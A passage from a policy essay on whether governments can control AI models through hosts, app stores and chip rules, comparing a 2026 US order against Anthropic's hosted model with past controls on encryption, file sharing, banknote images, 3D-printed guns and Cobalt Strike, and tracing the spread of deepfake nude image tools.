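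The letter seems to assume that the model is controlled technology and that letting somebody use it *releases* the technology, so a foreigner's access is an export. Critics mostly dispute that use is a release, because a user sends a prompt and receives an answer but never sees the weights or the code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the department itself said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. The deemed-export rule also leaves out *object code*, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the readable source code from it.

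The department had also said in three opinions, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software over the internet is not an export, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power.

The Commerce Department's best answer is that a foreign laboratory may eventually get much of the technology through distillation, which means training its own model on another model's answers. Anthropic has complained of Chinese laboratories doing this. But reconstructing source code is also a laborious form of copying, and the rules don't treat the possibility of it as an export.

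Rozenshtein, who finds the government's legal framework at least plausible, distinguishes controls on the model's weights, on its answers and on access to it. Export law fits the weights best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a rule about them would mainly affect its foreign staff, possibly including people needed to fix the problem. Some answers might count as controlled technology, such as those containing what somebody needs to build a cyber weapon. That would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify blocking all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters didn't work, and the two sides disputed whether they did.

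The letter also relied on a provision about military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the order a week later. A statute written for the purpose would give a government a stronger legal basis for controlling AI through hosts.

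### The same order against a downloaded model

Suppose the department had sent the same letter about Ergo, Amazon's open-weight model, after thousands of people had downloaded it. Amazon is American and easy to find, so this example is fairly favorable to the department.

| Step | Claude Fable 5, hosted by Anthropic | Ergo on a rented cloud machine | Ergo on the user's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
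| Find somebody to order | Anthropic | The cloud host, if it can tell which customers run Ergo | Only the owner of each copy, whom the government can't identify |
| Check nationality | Not possible at short notice, so Anthropic blocked everyone | The host knows who pays, but not who uses the customer's service | Nobody is there to check |
| Switch the model off | Done within hours | The host can shut the machine down | Fails |
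| Add a safeguard | Reaches every user at once | The customer chooses whether to install it | The owner chooses, and can remove it |
| Lift the order | Access returned the next day | The customer starts the machine again | Nothing to restore |

The legal basis would also be weaker. The export regulations exempt software that its makers have widely disseminated, as the Harvard Law Review points out. Even the Biden administration's abandoned rule on model weights did not cover open models.

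Amazon and the American model libraries could at most stop new downloads. The department couldn't be sure of compelling even Moonshot, which developed Kimi K3 and published its weights on 27 July.

The argument about intermediaries still holds after publication in the middle column. Rented computing power is a plausible example of the chokepoints where Khawam thinks export controls can still work. Since 19 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China and some other countries. Data centres have to investigate who owns their customers. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

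Licensing the chip avoids the argument about whether access to a chip is an export, because the chip itself is shipped across a border. The rule also makes the data centre answerable for whom it serves afterwards. Its main aim is to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models, but running the largest models also takes rented chips. The rule does nothing about a model on a laptop, and export controls do little about an American who misuses a model at home, as Just Security has observed.

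### Local users and foreign hosts

Of the companies described above, only the operating-system vendor can still restrict a person who has installed a model with Ollama. Regulating every host would lead more people to install models this way.

Hosts can also be foreign. Alibaba runs a model library, ModelScope, outside the reach of American takedown orders. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) presents the June reversal as a sign of how hard it is to restrict one company's model while others offer something comparable. This is only part of the explanation, since the department and Anthropic both credited the new safeguards, but the difficulty would have grown with time. Just Security similarly argues that shutting down American open-weight models would send much of the world to Chinese ones.

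Governments can put pressure on hosts in other countries. Lawfare describes a proposal to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that sanctions are "on the table". A foreign host may still depend on card payments, app stores and American chips. These measures would deter a bank or a hospital, which has lawyers and a reputation to protect, but would have less effect on a criminal who can pay in cryptocurrency.

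### When extra effort is enough

Supporters can accept all this and still argue that a rule is useful if it stops most people. How useful it is depends on how much of the harm those people do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people would misuse a tool if app stores carried it, and that removing it deters 9,000 of them. If everyone does equal harm, total harm falls by 90 percent. But the 1,000 who persist are probably the most active, and if they did half the harm, the total falls by only 50 percent. If one of them repackages the tool as a new app, the other 9,000 can also return until the store finds it.

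So extra effort helps most where many casual users each do a little damage, for instance by harassing people they know. It helps less against organised fraud, because a gang that expects to make millions can pay somebody to install a model, and Puri's simulated fraud campaigns needed no more than ten old chips. It should hold back novice hackers more than professionals, although professionals who want the largest open-weight models will mostly have to rent machines, and a host may notice them. It helps very little against a group trying to make a pathogen, because one determined user is enough.

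Getting around such controls also takes less effort over time. A rule that pushes people from an easy app to a difficult installer loses its effect when someone makes the installer easy, so regulators would have to keep acting against new products.

### A few companies with power over everyone's tools

The more a government relies on intermediaries, the more it matters who they are. Google makes AI models, rents out computing power, and runs an app store, a browser and a phone operating system. Microsoft owns Windows and GitHub and runs a large cloud business. In June, Amazon was an investor in Anthropic, its supplier of computing power, a host that offered Fable 5 to customers, and the company whose report led to the shutdown. No account suggests that Amazon acted in bad faith, but a regulator that relies on such companies will often face conflicts of interest.

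These companies can act without a court or a law. In December 2010, after WikiLeaks began publishing secret American diplomatic cables, Amazon stopped hosting it and Visa and Mastercard stopped processing donations to it, all without a court order. Governments can also quietly ask companies for what they might not win in court. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that when Commerce partly relaxed its order on 26 June, OpenAI was limiting its own new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners because officials had asked it to. Repressive governments can also act through these companies. In 2017 Apple removed many programs used to get round censorship from its Chinese app store because Chinese law required a licence for them.

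Hosts also have to do some monitoring to exercise control. Anthropic requires Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can study attempts to get around the safeguards. Mistakes in using this control also spread widely. The June order affected businesses that had built Fable 5 into their own products, and some may not have known which of their tools used it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised them to check for software that switches automatically to the latest model.

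Better procedure would remove some of the danger. The four House members asked Lutnick who decides when access returns and by what criteria, whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem, and whether the department had judged all models by the same standard. A statute could require answers to these questions before an order takes effect, or soon after in an emergency. Anthropic says it accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under such a process. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, made much the same point in CyberScoop, calling the episode "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

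Rules for officials would not bind a company that acts on its own initiative. The European Union's Digital Services Act partly fills this gap by requiring hosting companies to give reasons when they remove a user's posts, and all but the smallest platforms to hear complaints. But it doesn't give customers a right to keep using a particular model. For now, the surest protection against a host's decision is to have a copy of an open-weight model. A government that blocked local use to make intermediaries more effective would therefore also make their mistakes harder to escape.

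## What past attempts to control software achieved

Governments and companies have tried versions of all three answers on earlier software. The United States restricted encryption before it spread. The music industry fought file sharing for years and then found a way to compete with it. Central banks and a security company worked through the firms that make, sell and host software. The other attempts had quite different results from the restrictions on encryption, which people cite most readily as proof that nobody can control code.

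### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. American law treated encryption software as a munition, so exporters needed a licence. The rule caused little trouble while the customers were armies and banks. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet.

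Federal investigators spent about three years looking into whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence, and dropped the case in early 1996 without charges. By then his supporters had found that the rules covered software on a disk but not in a printed book, and in 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code on paper. Anybody could send the book overseas, where a reader could scan the pages and turn them back into a working program, as volunteers in Europe did with a later version. PGP was both research code and an installable program, and the government managed to put pressure only on its author.

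Companies were easier to restrain. Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, produced an American edition with keys of 128 bits and an international one with keys of 40. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, and an attacker may have to try them all. For a computer that tests ten million keys a second:

- 40 bits give about 1.1 trillion keys, which take about 30 hours
- 56 bits give 65,536 times as many, which take about 230 years
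- 128 bits would take far longer than the age of the universe

Getting the American edition was so inconvenient that most people, even in the United States, ended up with the weak one. The rule therefore restricted ordinary users, including many it was meant to protect.

Encryption limited to a fixed number of bits also becomes easier to break as computing gets cheaper. If the price of computation halves every two years, roughly the rate Pilz and colleagues cite, each extra bit keeps the cost of an attack level for two more years, so going from 40 bits to 56 keeps it level for 32. The officials who set the 40-bit limit wanted encryption that only a well-equipped intelligence agency could break, but students were breaking it within a few years.

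The US government relaxed its export controls on encryption in stages. In 1996 President Clinton took commercial encryption off the munitions list and put the Commerce Department in charge of its export. For a while exporters could ship 56-bit products if they promised to add *key recovery*, a means for the authorities to obtain a user's key. The department dropped that condition in 1999, and in 2000 it freed most retail products and publicly available source code from the limits on key length. Some notification rules and embargoes remain.

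The government loosened its encryption rules while a court challenge to them was still pending, though popular accounts often credit the courts. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish his own encryption method, had sued the government and won. In 1999 a federal appeals court agreed that source code is expressive, though it distinguished source code from the object code that a computer runs. The court then withdrew its opinion and decided to rehear the case, but the rules changed before any rehearing. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) reviews later rulings. Another appeals court protected source code in 2000, and a third considered in 2001 whether the code was used to communicate with a person or with a machine. In 2026 the Third Circuit, ruling on files for 3D-printed guns, held that code is inherently functional and that anyone claiming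 protection must show an expressive purpose. Model weights would probably do worse on that test than Bernstein's source code.

Commercial pressure probably mattered at least as much as the lawsuits. Foreign programmers could write strong encryption too, online shops needed it, and American companies complained that weak products were costing them sales.

The policy delayed the widespread use of strong encryption, so it wasn't simply a failure. Determined users could get strong encryption from 1991, but it became standard in mass-market software only around 2000. That gap of about nine years is far longer than the few months by which open-weight AI models trail the most advanced models. Outsiders can't judge whether the delay was worthwhile, because that depends on what the intelligence agencies read in the meantime.

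The export controls continued to weaken security after they ended. When a browser connects to a website, the two first agree on an encryption method, and in 2015 many servers still accepted the old export versions. In an attack called FREAK, an attacker positioned between the browser and the server altered the opening messages so that the server used a 512-bit export key. (Keys of this type need to be much longer than Netscape's 40 or 128 bits to give the same protection.) The attacker then broke the key and could read or change the traffic. Researchers demonstrated FREAK using the public website of the National Security Agency, which had been among the strongest supporters of the controls. A second attack, Logjam, exploited another export method in a similar way.

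The 2015 flaws show that a deliberate weakness can stay in use for fifteen years after people stop wanting it, which is a warning about proposals to build licence checks and remote shutdown into AI chips.

### File sharing

Napster, launched in 1999, let people copy music from one another's computers. The songs stayed on users' computers, but Napster's servers held the index of who had what, so the application depended on a hosted service. Record companies sued, and the case came before Marilyn Hall Patel, the judge who had earlier ruled for Bernstein. By July 2001 Napster said that its filter caught 99.4 percent of infringing files. Patel ordered the service to stay offline until it could stop all of them, and it never reopened in its original form.

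Napster's users already had alternatives. Gnutella, which a small team had released in 2000, had no central index. Each computer passed a search on to its neighbours, so closing a company would not stop the network. Kazaa and BitTorrent followed. Napster was filtering nearly everything by the time it closed. Some of its users would have left anyway, but the closure sent many of them to systems with no filtering.

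The record companies next sued the companies that distributed the software and, between 2003 and 2008, about 35,000 users in the United States. Lower courts had cleared Grokster, one of the distributors, because its program had lawful uses and the company had no control over what people did with it. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that a company is liable if its words or actions show that it distributes a tool to promote infringement. Grokster had tried to attract former Napster users, built no filter to block infringing files and earned more from advertising as copying increased. It shut down that November.

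The ruling against Grokster did not affect BitTorrent's basic design, which people also use to distribute free software and other large files. It lets courts punish sellers who advertise misuse without punishing those who offer a general tool. For AI, the ruling would apply much more readily to an app marketed for fraud than to a model library.

A better product eventually drew most listeners away from piracy. Apple began selling single songs in 2003, and Spotify started in 2008 with a large licensed catalogue that people could hear by paying a monthly fee or listening to advertisements. Annual revenue from recorded music in the United States fell by more than half between 1999 and 2014, then recovered, mostly through streaming. Economists disagree about how much of the fall was due to copying, and the recovery shows only that the industry could prosper while piracy continued. Streaming worked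 because most Napster users wanted music and had no particular wish to infringe copyright.

Local AI models may bring back the enforcement problem. *Running a Tintin model locally on your laptop might just transform copyright*, an essay from 2026, observes that running a model locally probably removes guardrails such as refusals and keyword filters. A hosted service can block requests to draw Tintin, but a publisher has less chance of stopping a picture made on a laptop. The essay connects this to *Like Company*, a case against Google at the European Union's highest court. One argument there is that judges assessing an AI system's output should also consider the copying done to train it. If the court accepted that, a publisher might be able to pursue the developer for pictures made by users the publisher can't find, much as the record companies turned from listeners to Grokster.

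### Banknote detection

Adobe Photoshop is likely to block anyone who tries to open a scan of a modern banknote. This is the longest-running control of its kind, and it works in the background of products people already own.

Two marks on banknotes make detection possible. One is a pattern of small coloured circles, which most modern copiers and scanners detect with their *firmware*, or built-in software. A machine that finds the pattern stops the copy or distorts it, according to Veilleux-Lepage (2024) in *Blocking the Blueprint*. The other is a digital watermark from the American company Digimarc, embedded in the note's artwork. Image software that finds the watermark halts and shows a message directing the user to a website about the rules for reproducing money, according to Mitchell in *Digimarc CDS Contract Extended*. Digimarc's contract runs to the end of 2029.

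The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (CBCDG) supplies the system. The central bank governors of the G10, a group of rich countries, authorised its development in 2000. The CBCDG says it now has 36 members. No law required software makers to take part. The group says they did so because counterfeit money harms their customers and the public. The terms also made it easy for them to agree. According to GCN (2004), the central banks gave the code away free and signed confidentiality agreements with the companies. They also asked Adobe not to publicise it. Adobe lost almost no sales by taking part, because hardly any paying customers buy Photoshop to counterfeit money.

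The system has obvious gaps. The National Research Council's *A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes* (2007) noted that suitable image software ranged from free to very expensive, and a forger can look for a program without the detector. It also described how quickly the rest of the forger's equipment had improved. An image-processing system that cost about $1 million in 1981 was worse than one that cost under $2,000, computer included, a quarter of a century later. That means the price halved about every three years. Each round of upgrades made the work easier for a skilled user, and people now worry about the same pattern with AI.

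Even so, forgery remains rare. Authorities withdrew 444,000 counterfeit euro notes in 2025, 20 percent fewer than the year before, according to the ECB's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026). Banque de France's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026) gives the rate as 14 per million genuine notes, one of the lowest since the euro began. Neither bank credits detection software in particular. Raised print, watermarks and shifting colours also protect the notes, and people use less cash than they used to. The figures are consistent with the software helping, but nobody has published a test that isolates its effect.

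These controls also had drawbacks. The detector blocked designers who had lawful reasons to show money, and the companies that installed it could not inspect its code. The central banks maintain that the detector cannot track anyone. But many colour printers have a separate anti-counterfeiting feature, which prints tiny yellow dots that record the printer's serial number and the time of printing. The public learned of the dots only in 2004. Because the dots targeted forgers, few people objected to them, but Veilleux-Lepage reports a belief that they also helped to identify Reality Winner, an American contractor who leaked a classified document.

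### Guns from 3D printers

Several American states now want to apply the banknote method to 3D-printed guns. A 3D printer builds an object in thin layers. A program called a *slicer* converts a digital design into instructions for each layer, and the printer's firmware carries them out. Blocking software could run in the slicer or the firmware and refuse designs that would produce a gun or certain gun parts.

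The reason for targeting the printer also comes up in the debate over model weights. 3D Printing Industry explains that people can copy, alter and pass on design files, so a rule about the files reaches very few of the people who have them. Printers, by contrast, are physical products with identifiable makers.

New York was first, and *As California Debates AB 2047, New York’s Law Targeting 3D Printed Guns* records that Governor Kathy Hochul signed its law on 27 May 2026 as part of the state budget. Lieb (2026) of the Associated Press reports that a panel of experts will write the standards, and printer makers will have to comply from 2029, or later if the panel finds that the technology isn't ready.

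California followed on 26 September with Assembly Bill 2047, one of several gun measures listed in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence* (2026). Its effect depends on whether ASTM International, a private body that writes technical standards, publishes one for blocking gun designs. According to CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), by July 2027 the state's Department of Justice must start checking every quarter for such a standard. If ASTM has published one, the department gets up to 24 months to issue its own rules. If there is still no standard by July 2029, the department can stop checking. A standard published just before that deadline could therefore mean state rules as late as mid-2031.

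Legislators weakened the bill considerably before passing it. The June draft would have banned the sale of printers without blockers from December 2029 and made it a crime to disable a blocker to make guns. The official summary of the final law includes neither the fixed date nor the crime. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology* that the law exempts printers people already own. Stevenson (2026) calls the law "effectively neutered" in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement* and expects ASTM never to issue a standard, because he thinks reliable detection is impossible.

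Gun files are harder to detect than banknotes, though Stevenson overstates the difficulty. Central banks print a mark on every note so that machines will recognise it. Gun designers have no reason to mark their files, so blocking software has to judge by shape. Veilleux-Lepage cites a count of more than 2,100 printable gun designs from 2021 to 2023. Many are slight variations on others, which a list of known files can miss. He suggests using machine learning to catch new variants. Lieb reports that a company selling shape-matching software calls the method mature. He also quotes Rory Mir of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who warns that harmless pipes and even an S-shaped wall hook can resemble gun parts.

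Suppose people print a million objects, 100 of them gun parts, and a blocker catches 95 percent of the gun parts but wrongly stops 1 percent of everything else. It blocks 95 gun parts and about 10,000 harmless objects, so more than 99 percent of its refusals are mistakes. To bring mistakes down to half of its refusals, it would have to wrongly block fewer than one harmless object in 10,000. A detector that looks for a deliberate mark can plausibly do that, but it would be much harder for one that judges shapes, especially when people change their designs to get past it.

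Knowingly or not, the lawmakers applied one lesson from the Napster case. The June draft barred the state from demanding the perfect detection that Judge Patel had demanded of Napster.

Anyone can also remove a blocker from an open-source slicer, because its code is public. The June draft would have let a manufacturer solve this by building a printer that accepts instructions from only one approved program. That makes evasion harder but takes away a freedom that hobbyists value. *Don't Repeat NY's 3D Printing Blunder* (Mir, 2026) describes New York's requirement as surveillance and censorship. Syracuse Law Review's *"Blueprint Blocking" is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* says it is unsettled whether the code of a gun design is more like protected speech or a gun part.

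Neither state has yet required any 3D printer to carry a blocker, so any claim that 3D printing shows the banknote method can or can't extend to wider uses is still a prediction.

### Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike is the most recent case with results, and the closest in subject to AI hacking tools. It is a commercial program, first developed in 2012, that security testers use to imitate an attack on a client's network. The tester installs a small program on a machine in the network, and it reports to a server that the tester controls. Criminals obtained cracked copies, in which someone has disabled the licence check, and used them to spread ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

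Fortra, which bought the product in 2020, couldn't delete copies from criminals' computers. In 2023 it joined Microsoft and Health-ISAC, an association through which health organisations share warnings about threats, in targeting the servers. On 31 March that year a federal court in New York allowed them to disrupt the infrastructure behind the cracked copies. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) explained that the company's crime unit had previously disrupted the servers behind particular families of malicious software. This time the unit set out to remove illegal copies of a legitimate tool wherever they appeared, and it expected the work to be ongoing.

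The work became routine, and most of it is automated. The partners scan the internet for servers running unauthorised copies, check them and notify the companies hosting them. In July 2024 Europol, the European Union's police agency, announced the removal of nearly 600 servers, SecurityWeek reported. The campaign also closed more than 200 malicious internet domains, according to ITPro's *Cobalt Strike abusers have been dealt a hammer blow*.

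The number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike seen in use fell by 80 percent in the two years to March 2025, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*. Fortra's *Cobalt Strike Takedown Effort Cuts Cracked Versions by 80%* (2025) adds that dwell time in the United States fell to less than a week, and attributes much of the improvement to the automated notices.

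Fortra produced the count itself and has a reputation to protect. The count also covers only what a scan can find, so it would fall if criminals hid their servers better. More importantly, it measures copies of one product rather than attacks. Comparable tools exist, some of them free and open source, and criminals had begun using them before the campaign started. Fortra's figure would look the same if every gang had switched tools. Still, the campaign made attackers' work harder by making the most popular tool unreliable, and it did so without limiting what licensed testers could do.

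The method worked on an installed program because the program was useless to an attacker without a server on the public internet. A scanner could find that server, and a hosting company could remove it. An AI model on a laptop needs no such server, although a criminal using the model may still need internet domains, email accounts and somewhere to receive stolen data.

### The cases side by side

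| Case | Target and form | Who came under control | Result | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, 1991–2000 | Strong encryption, as research code, an installer and a function built into browsers | American software companies; PGP's author for a time | PGP spread anyway, but most browser users had weak keys for years | Poorer security for ordinary users; flaws still open in 2015 |
| File sharing, from 1999 | Unlicensed copying, first through an app with a hosted index and then through apps without one | Napster; distributors who promoted infringement; some users | Users moved to decentralised systems, then many moved to licensed streaming | Lawsuits against thousands of individuals; years of falling revenue |
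| Banknotes, from about 2000 | Images of money, through background functions in editors and copiers | Manufacturers, by agreement | Counterfeits are rare, though the software's share of the credit is unknown | Secret code; obstacles for lawful designers |
| 3D-printed guns, from 2026 | Gun designs, through a planned background function in printers | Printer makers and sellers | No requirement in force yet | Probably many wrong refusals; loss of privacy and choice |
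| Cobalt Strike, from 2023 | Unlicensed copies of an installed program that needs a server | Hosting companies and domain providers | Visible copies down 80 percent by Fortra's count | Permanent effort; criminals can change tools |

### What separates success from failure

The encryption limits on Netscape and the banknote detection in Adobe's products both concerned a function inside popular software from a few American companies. The encryption limits collapsed within a decade, while banknote detection has lasted for more than twenty years. Having few suppliers made both controls possible but can't explain why only one lasted.

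The better explanation is how much each rule prohibited. Banknote detection forbids copying one kind of image that few people need to copy, so Adobe had little reason to fight it. The encryption limits denied foreign customers something that every bank and online shop would soon depend on, which gave Netscape a growing reason to fight them. A narrow prohibition also keeps mistakes rare. Fortra could act against a cracked copy without asking what its owner was doing with it, since nobody had a right to run one.

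A *lawful substitute* works on people whose aims are innocent or nearly so. It decided the outcome in music. It helped in a smaller way with banknotes, because the central banks' website directs people to approved images of money. The lawful version of Cobalt Strike kept honest customers on Fortra's side but did nothing to satisfy criminals, who couldn't get a licence.

How much leakage is tolerable depends partly on the harm and partly on what the enforcer chooses to accept. Central banks can tolerate 14 forgeries per million notes because the other notes still hold their value. Patel would not accept a filter that missed 0.6 percent of infringing files, although the record industry later prospered while far more than that still circulated.

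Five cases, one of them unfinished and none chosen at random, can't prove that all four conditions are necessary. But they suggest that having few suppliers is nearly indispensable, and that it sustains control for only a few years when the forbidden thing is broadly useful.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

Phil Zimmermann wrote PGP alone and a small team wrote Gnutella, but training a frontier AI model costs so much that only a small number of developers do it. Having so few developers to regulate puts governments in a stronger position than the officials who investigated Zimmermann. The advantage is greatest before a developer publishes the model's weights. Until then, the developer can change the model at a government's request, as Netscape could change its browser. Afterwards, the model is more like PGP, except that the largest models need hardware few people own. The cost of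 training a model to a fixed level of capability also keeps falling, so the number of possible suppliers grows.

AI also differs from music in that suppliers continually update it. A song copied in 1999 sounds as good today, while an AI model soon performs poorly compared with newer ones. Most users will therefore keep returning to suppliers, as listeners returned to Spotify for the next album. Criminals may not need to, because an old model that can do a particular harmful job stays dangerous. Microsoft described the cracked Cobalt Strike copies as "legacy" versions, and they were good enough for ransomware long after Fortra had improved the product.

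The breadth of AI's uses makes the success with banknotes harder to repeat. Computer code, medical advice and persuasive letters carry no watermark that identifies them as harmful. A program's owner and a thief can use identical words to ask an AI to find a flaw in it. Anthropic's new filter for Claude Fable 5 blocked additional harmless requests, which is the same problem that arose with 3D printers. The banknote precedent is stronger for AI products with much narrower purposes.

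The *harm from a single failure* also matters. An 80 percent cut in criminals' copies of a hacking tool is a good result, but the same cut would be a poor one for a tool that could help somebody start a pandemic. None of the five historical cases involved a harm of that kind, so they offer very little guidance on it. Supporters of strict control can fairly object that their opponents' favourite precedents concern email and music. But this doesn't show that strict control would work, and in none of the five cases did a control on copyable software stop every determined user.

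### Evidence that would settle it

The encryption precedent fits AI if restrictions on some suppliers mainly send users to others. This can be measured, because Anthropic's Fable 5 was unavailable for nearly three weeks in June 2026, and hosting companies and model libraries have records of what people used instead. A lasting rise in the use of foreign or local models would support the comparison. If most customers waited or moved to another hosted model with similar safeguards, suppliers have more control than PGP's history suggests.

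A detector's error rate on ordinary traffic would show whether the banknote approach can work for AI. Providers of hosted models could publish how many harmful requests their filters catch and how many harmless ones they refuse, measured on real users as well as on test questions. The filters would need to stay accurate when people rephrase their requests, and vendors would have to be willing to leave them on. If ASTM does produce a standard for 3D printers, the error rates it permits will give an early indication of whether detection can work without a deliberate mark.

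Streaming is the right comparison if people choose local models without safeguards mainly for price, privacy or convenience, because a hosted service or a background model could then attract them with the same advantages. Surveys could establish users' reasons, but they would be little help in understanding the minority who want a model without safeguards in order to do harm.

How well the Cobalt Strike comparison applies to AI depends on what criminals who use AI need besides the model. For each serious case, investigators could record whether the attacker used a hosted model, ran one on a rented machine or ran one locally, and which domains, accounts and servers the attack relied on. If most attacks pass through a few hosting companies, takedowns can be quite effective even when the weights are public. Measuring their effect would require counting attacks with all tools combined, before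 and after a takedown campaign, and comparing the change with that in a similar type of crime the campaign didn't target.

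## Does easier access cause more harm? The case of fake nude images

Software for making fake nude images of real people has taken every form from research code to a feature in a product that millions already use. Its history since 2017 makes it possible to test whether each drop in the effort required produces more victims, and whether it also leaves a government with fewer people to restrain.

### A forum, an installer and an app withdrawn within days

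In late 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos with the faces of famous actresses swapped in, and shared the code for making them. (*Deepfake* now means any realistic AI fake of a real person.) Using the code required programming skill, a good graphics card and many pictures of the victim, so nearly all the victims were celebrities.

In January 2018 another Reddit user turned the method into a Windows program, FakeApp. Its anonymous maker soon told reporters that it had passed 100,000 downloads. Nobody could check this figure, and it doesn't show how many images people made or how many victims there were. On 7 February Reddit banned the forum, which then had about 90,000 subscribers. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports that a site called MrDeepfakes opened a week later and became one of the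 largest of its kind.

Deeptrace, a company that tracked deepfakes, found 14,678 deepfake videos online in September 2019, up from 7,964 nine months earlier. Of the 14,678, 96 percent were pornographic. These figures are measured, but they cover only the videos the company could find.

DeepNude, a desktop program released in June 2019, needed only one photograph of a clothed woman to produce a fake nude, so anyone with a picture online could become a victim. The news site Motherboard wrote about the program on 26 June, and its makers withdrew it the next day, saying that "the probability that people will misuse it is too high". Buyers kept their copies, and other people passed copies on. GitHub deleted some versions in July. Deeptrace reported that the makers, despite withdrawing the software, then sold it to an anonymous buyer for $30,000.

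### Bots, websites and phone apps

People could soon use a version of DeepNude from their phones through a *bot*, an automated account, on the messaging service Telegram. Deeptrace, by then renamed Sensity, counted 104,852 women whose fake nudes had appeared in the bot's public channels by the end of July 2020. This is the best count of victims for any stage, but it is a minimum because it leaves out images that users kept or shared privately. In a poll in one of the channels, 63 percent of respondents said they were mainly interested in women they knew.

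In October 2024 the magazine WIRED found at least 50 similar bots. The user numbers shown on Telegram added up to 4 million a month, though one person may use several bots. Telegram removed the bots after WIRED asked about them, four years after Sensity's report.

Image quality improved sharply after August 2022, when the company Stability AI published the weights of its image model, Stable Diffusion. Hawkins and colleagues (2025) later counted nearly 35,000 downloadable model variants made to imitate particular people, almost all of them women. Commercial websites offered the same capability to people who wanted no part in the technical work. Several organisations have published traffic figures for these sites:

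- 24 million unique visitors to 34 services in September 2023, according to the research company Graphika
- over 200 million visits to 16 sites in the first half of 2024, or at least 33 million a month, according to San Francisco's city attorney
- an average of 18.5 million visitors a month to 85 sites in the first half of 2025, according to the publication Indicator
- over 38 million visits to ten sites in October 2026, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026)

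These figures aren't directly comparable, because one visitor can make many visits and the lists of sites differ. Still, they show no obvious surge in the use of dedicated websites since 2023, although the tools improved greatly.

Legal action against the operators was partly successful. San Francisco sued the people behind the 16 sites in August 2024, and by June 2025 ten were offline or blocked in California. That same month, Meta sued a Hong Kong company that had repeatedly got ads for its "nudify" apps past Meta's reviewers. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, fined one operator £50,000 in November 2025 for failing to check users' ages, which was the rule it could enforce at the time.

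*It Takes a Forum* (2026) records that investigations found more than 100 apps in Apple's and Google's stores that could make fake nude images. One of these investigations, by the Tech Transparency Project in January 2026, estimated that the apps had been downloaded 705 million times in total. That figure doesn't measure abuse, because many of the apps were general image editors or face-swappers that most people presumably downloaded for other purposes. Apple and Google had approved the apps for their stores, and removed dozens of them after the group got in touch.

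Pressure from payment firms and other suppliers has had mixed effects. MrDeepfakes shut down on 5 May 2025, blaming the loss of a "critical service provider". Civitai, a model library that hosted many of the variants Hawkins and colleagues counted, turned to cryptocurrency when a card processor dropped it, as Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro note.

### The Take It Down Act and the forums that grew

The US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act a week before MrDeepfakes closed, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. The act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI fakes, but it doesn't ban the tools used to make the fakes. Platforms must remove the images within 48 hours of a valid request.

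*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) cites an earlier audit of X, formerly Twitter, that shows why a deadline was needed. Reports of non-consensual nudity led to no removals in three weeks, while copyright complaints led to quick removals.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tested whether the House vote and the closure of MrDeepfakes reduced activity on three other sites, which they followed from November 2024 to September 2025. To estimate what would have happened otherwise in each site's deepfake section, they combined other pornography sections of the same site into a mixture whose activity had followed a similar path before the vote.

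| Site | Average weekly change against the estimate |
|---|---|
| "Website A", deepfake section | 737 more posts, 111 more newly active contributors |
| "Website B", AI-generated section | 103 more posts, 11 more newly active contributors |
| 4chan's board for adult requests | 3,294 more posts |

In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan board, 86 percent asked for fake intimate images, mostly of private individuals such as classmates and colleagues.

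People moving over from MrDeepfakes probably explain only part of this. That site had 1,880 contributors in its lifetime, while Website A had about 2,550 extra contributors over the 23 weeks (111 × 23). The comparison is imperfect, because some of the 2,550 may be the same people returning after a break, and some readers of MrDeepfakes may have started posting only after it closed.

The study is weaker evidence about the law. The vote and the closure came too close together to separate their effects, and activity on Website A began rising in March, before either. Better image generators could also have produced this pattern, because they would increase deepfake posts without affecting ordinary pornography. Platforms didn't have to meet the 48-hour deadline until May 2026, long after the data end. The study therefore shows that a criminal law and the loss of one big site did not suppress the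 activity, but it can't show whether compulsory removal does.

Britain has gone further towards banning the tools. It made sharing intimate deepfakes a crime in January 2024 and creating them a crime in February 2026. In December 2025 the government also announced an offence of making or supplying nudification tools, which it pursued through its Crime and Policing Bill.

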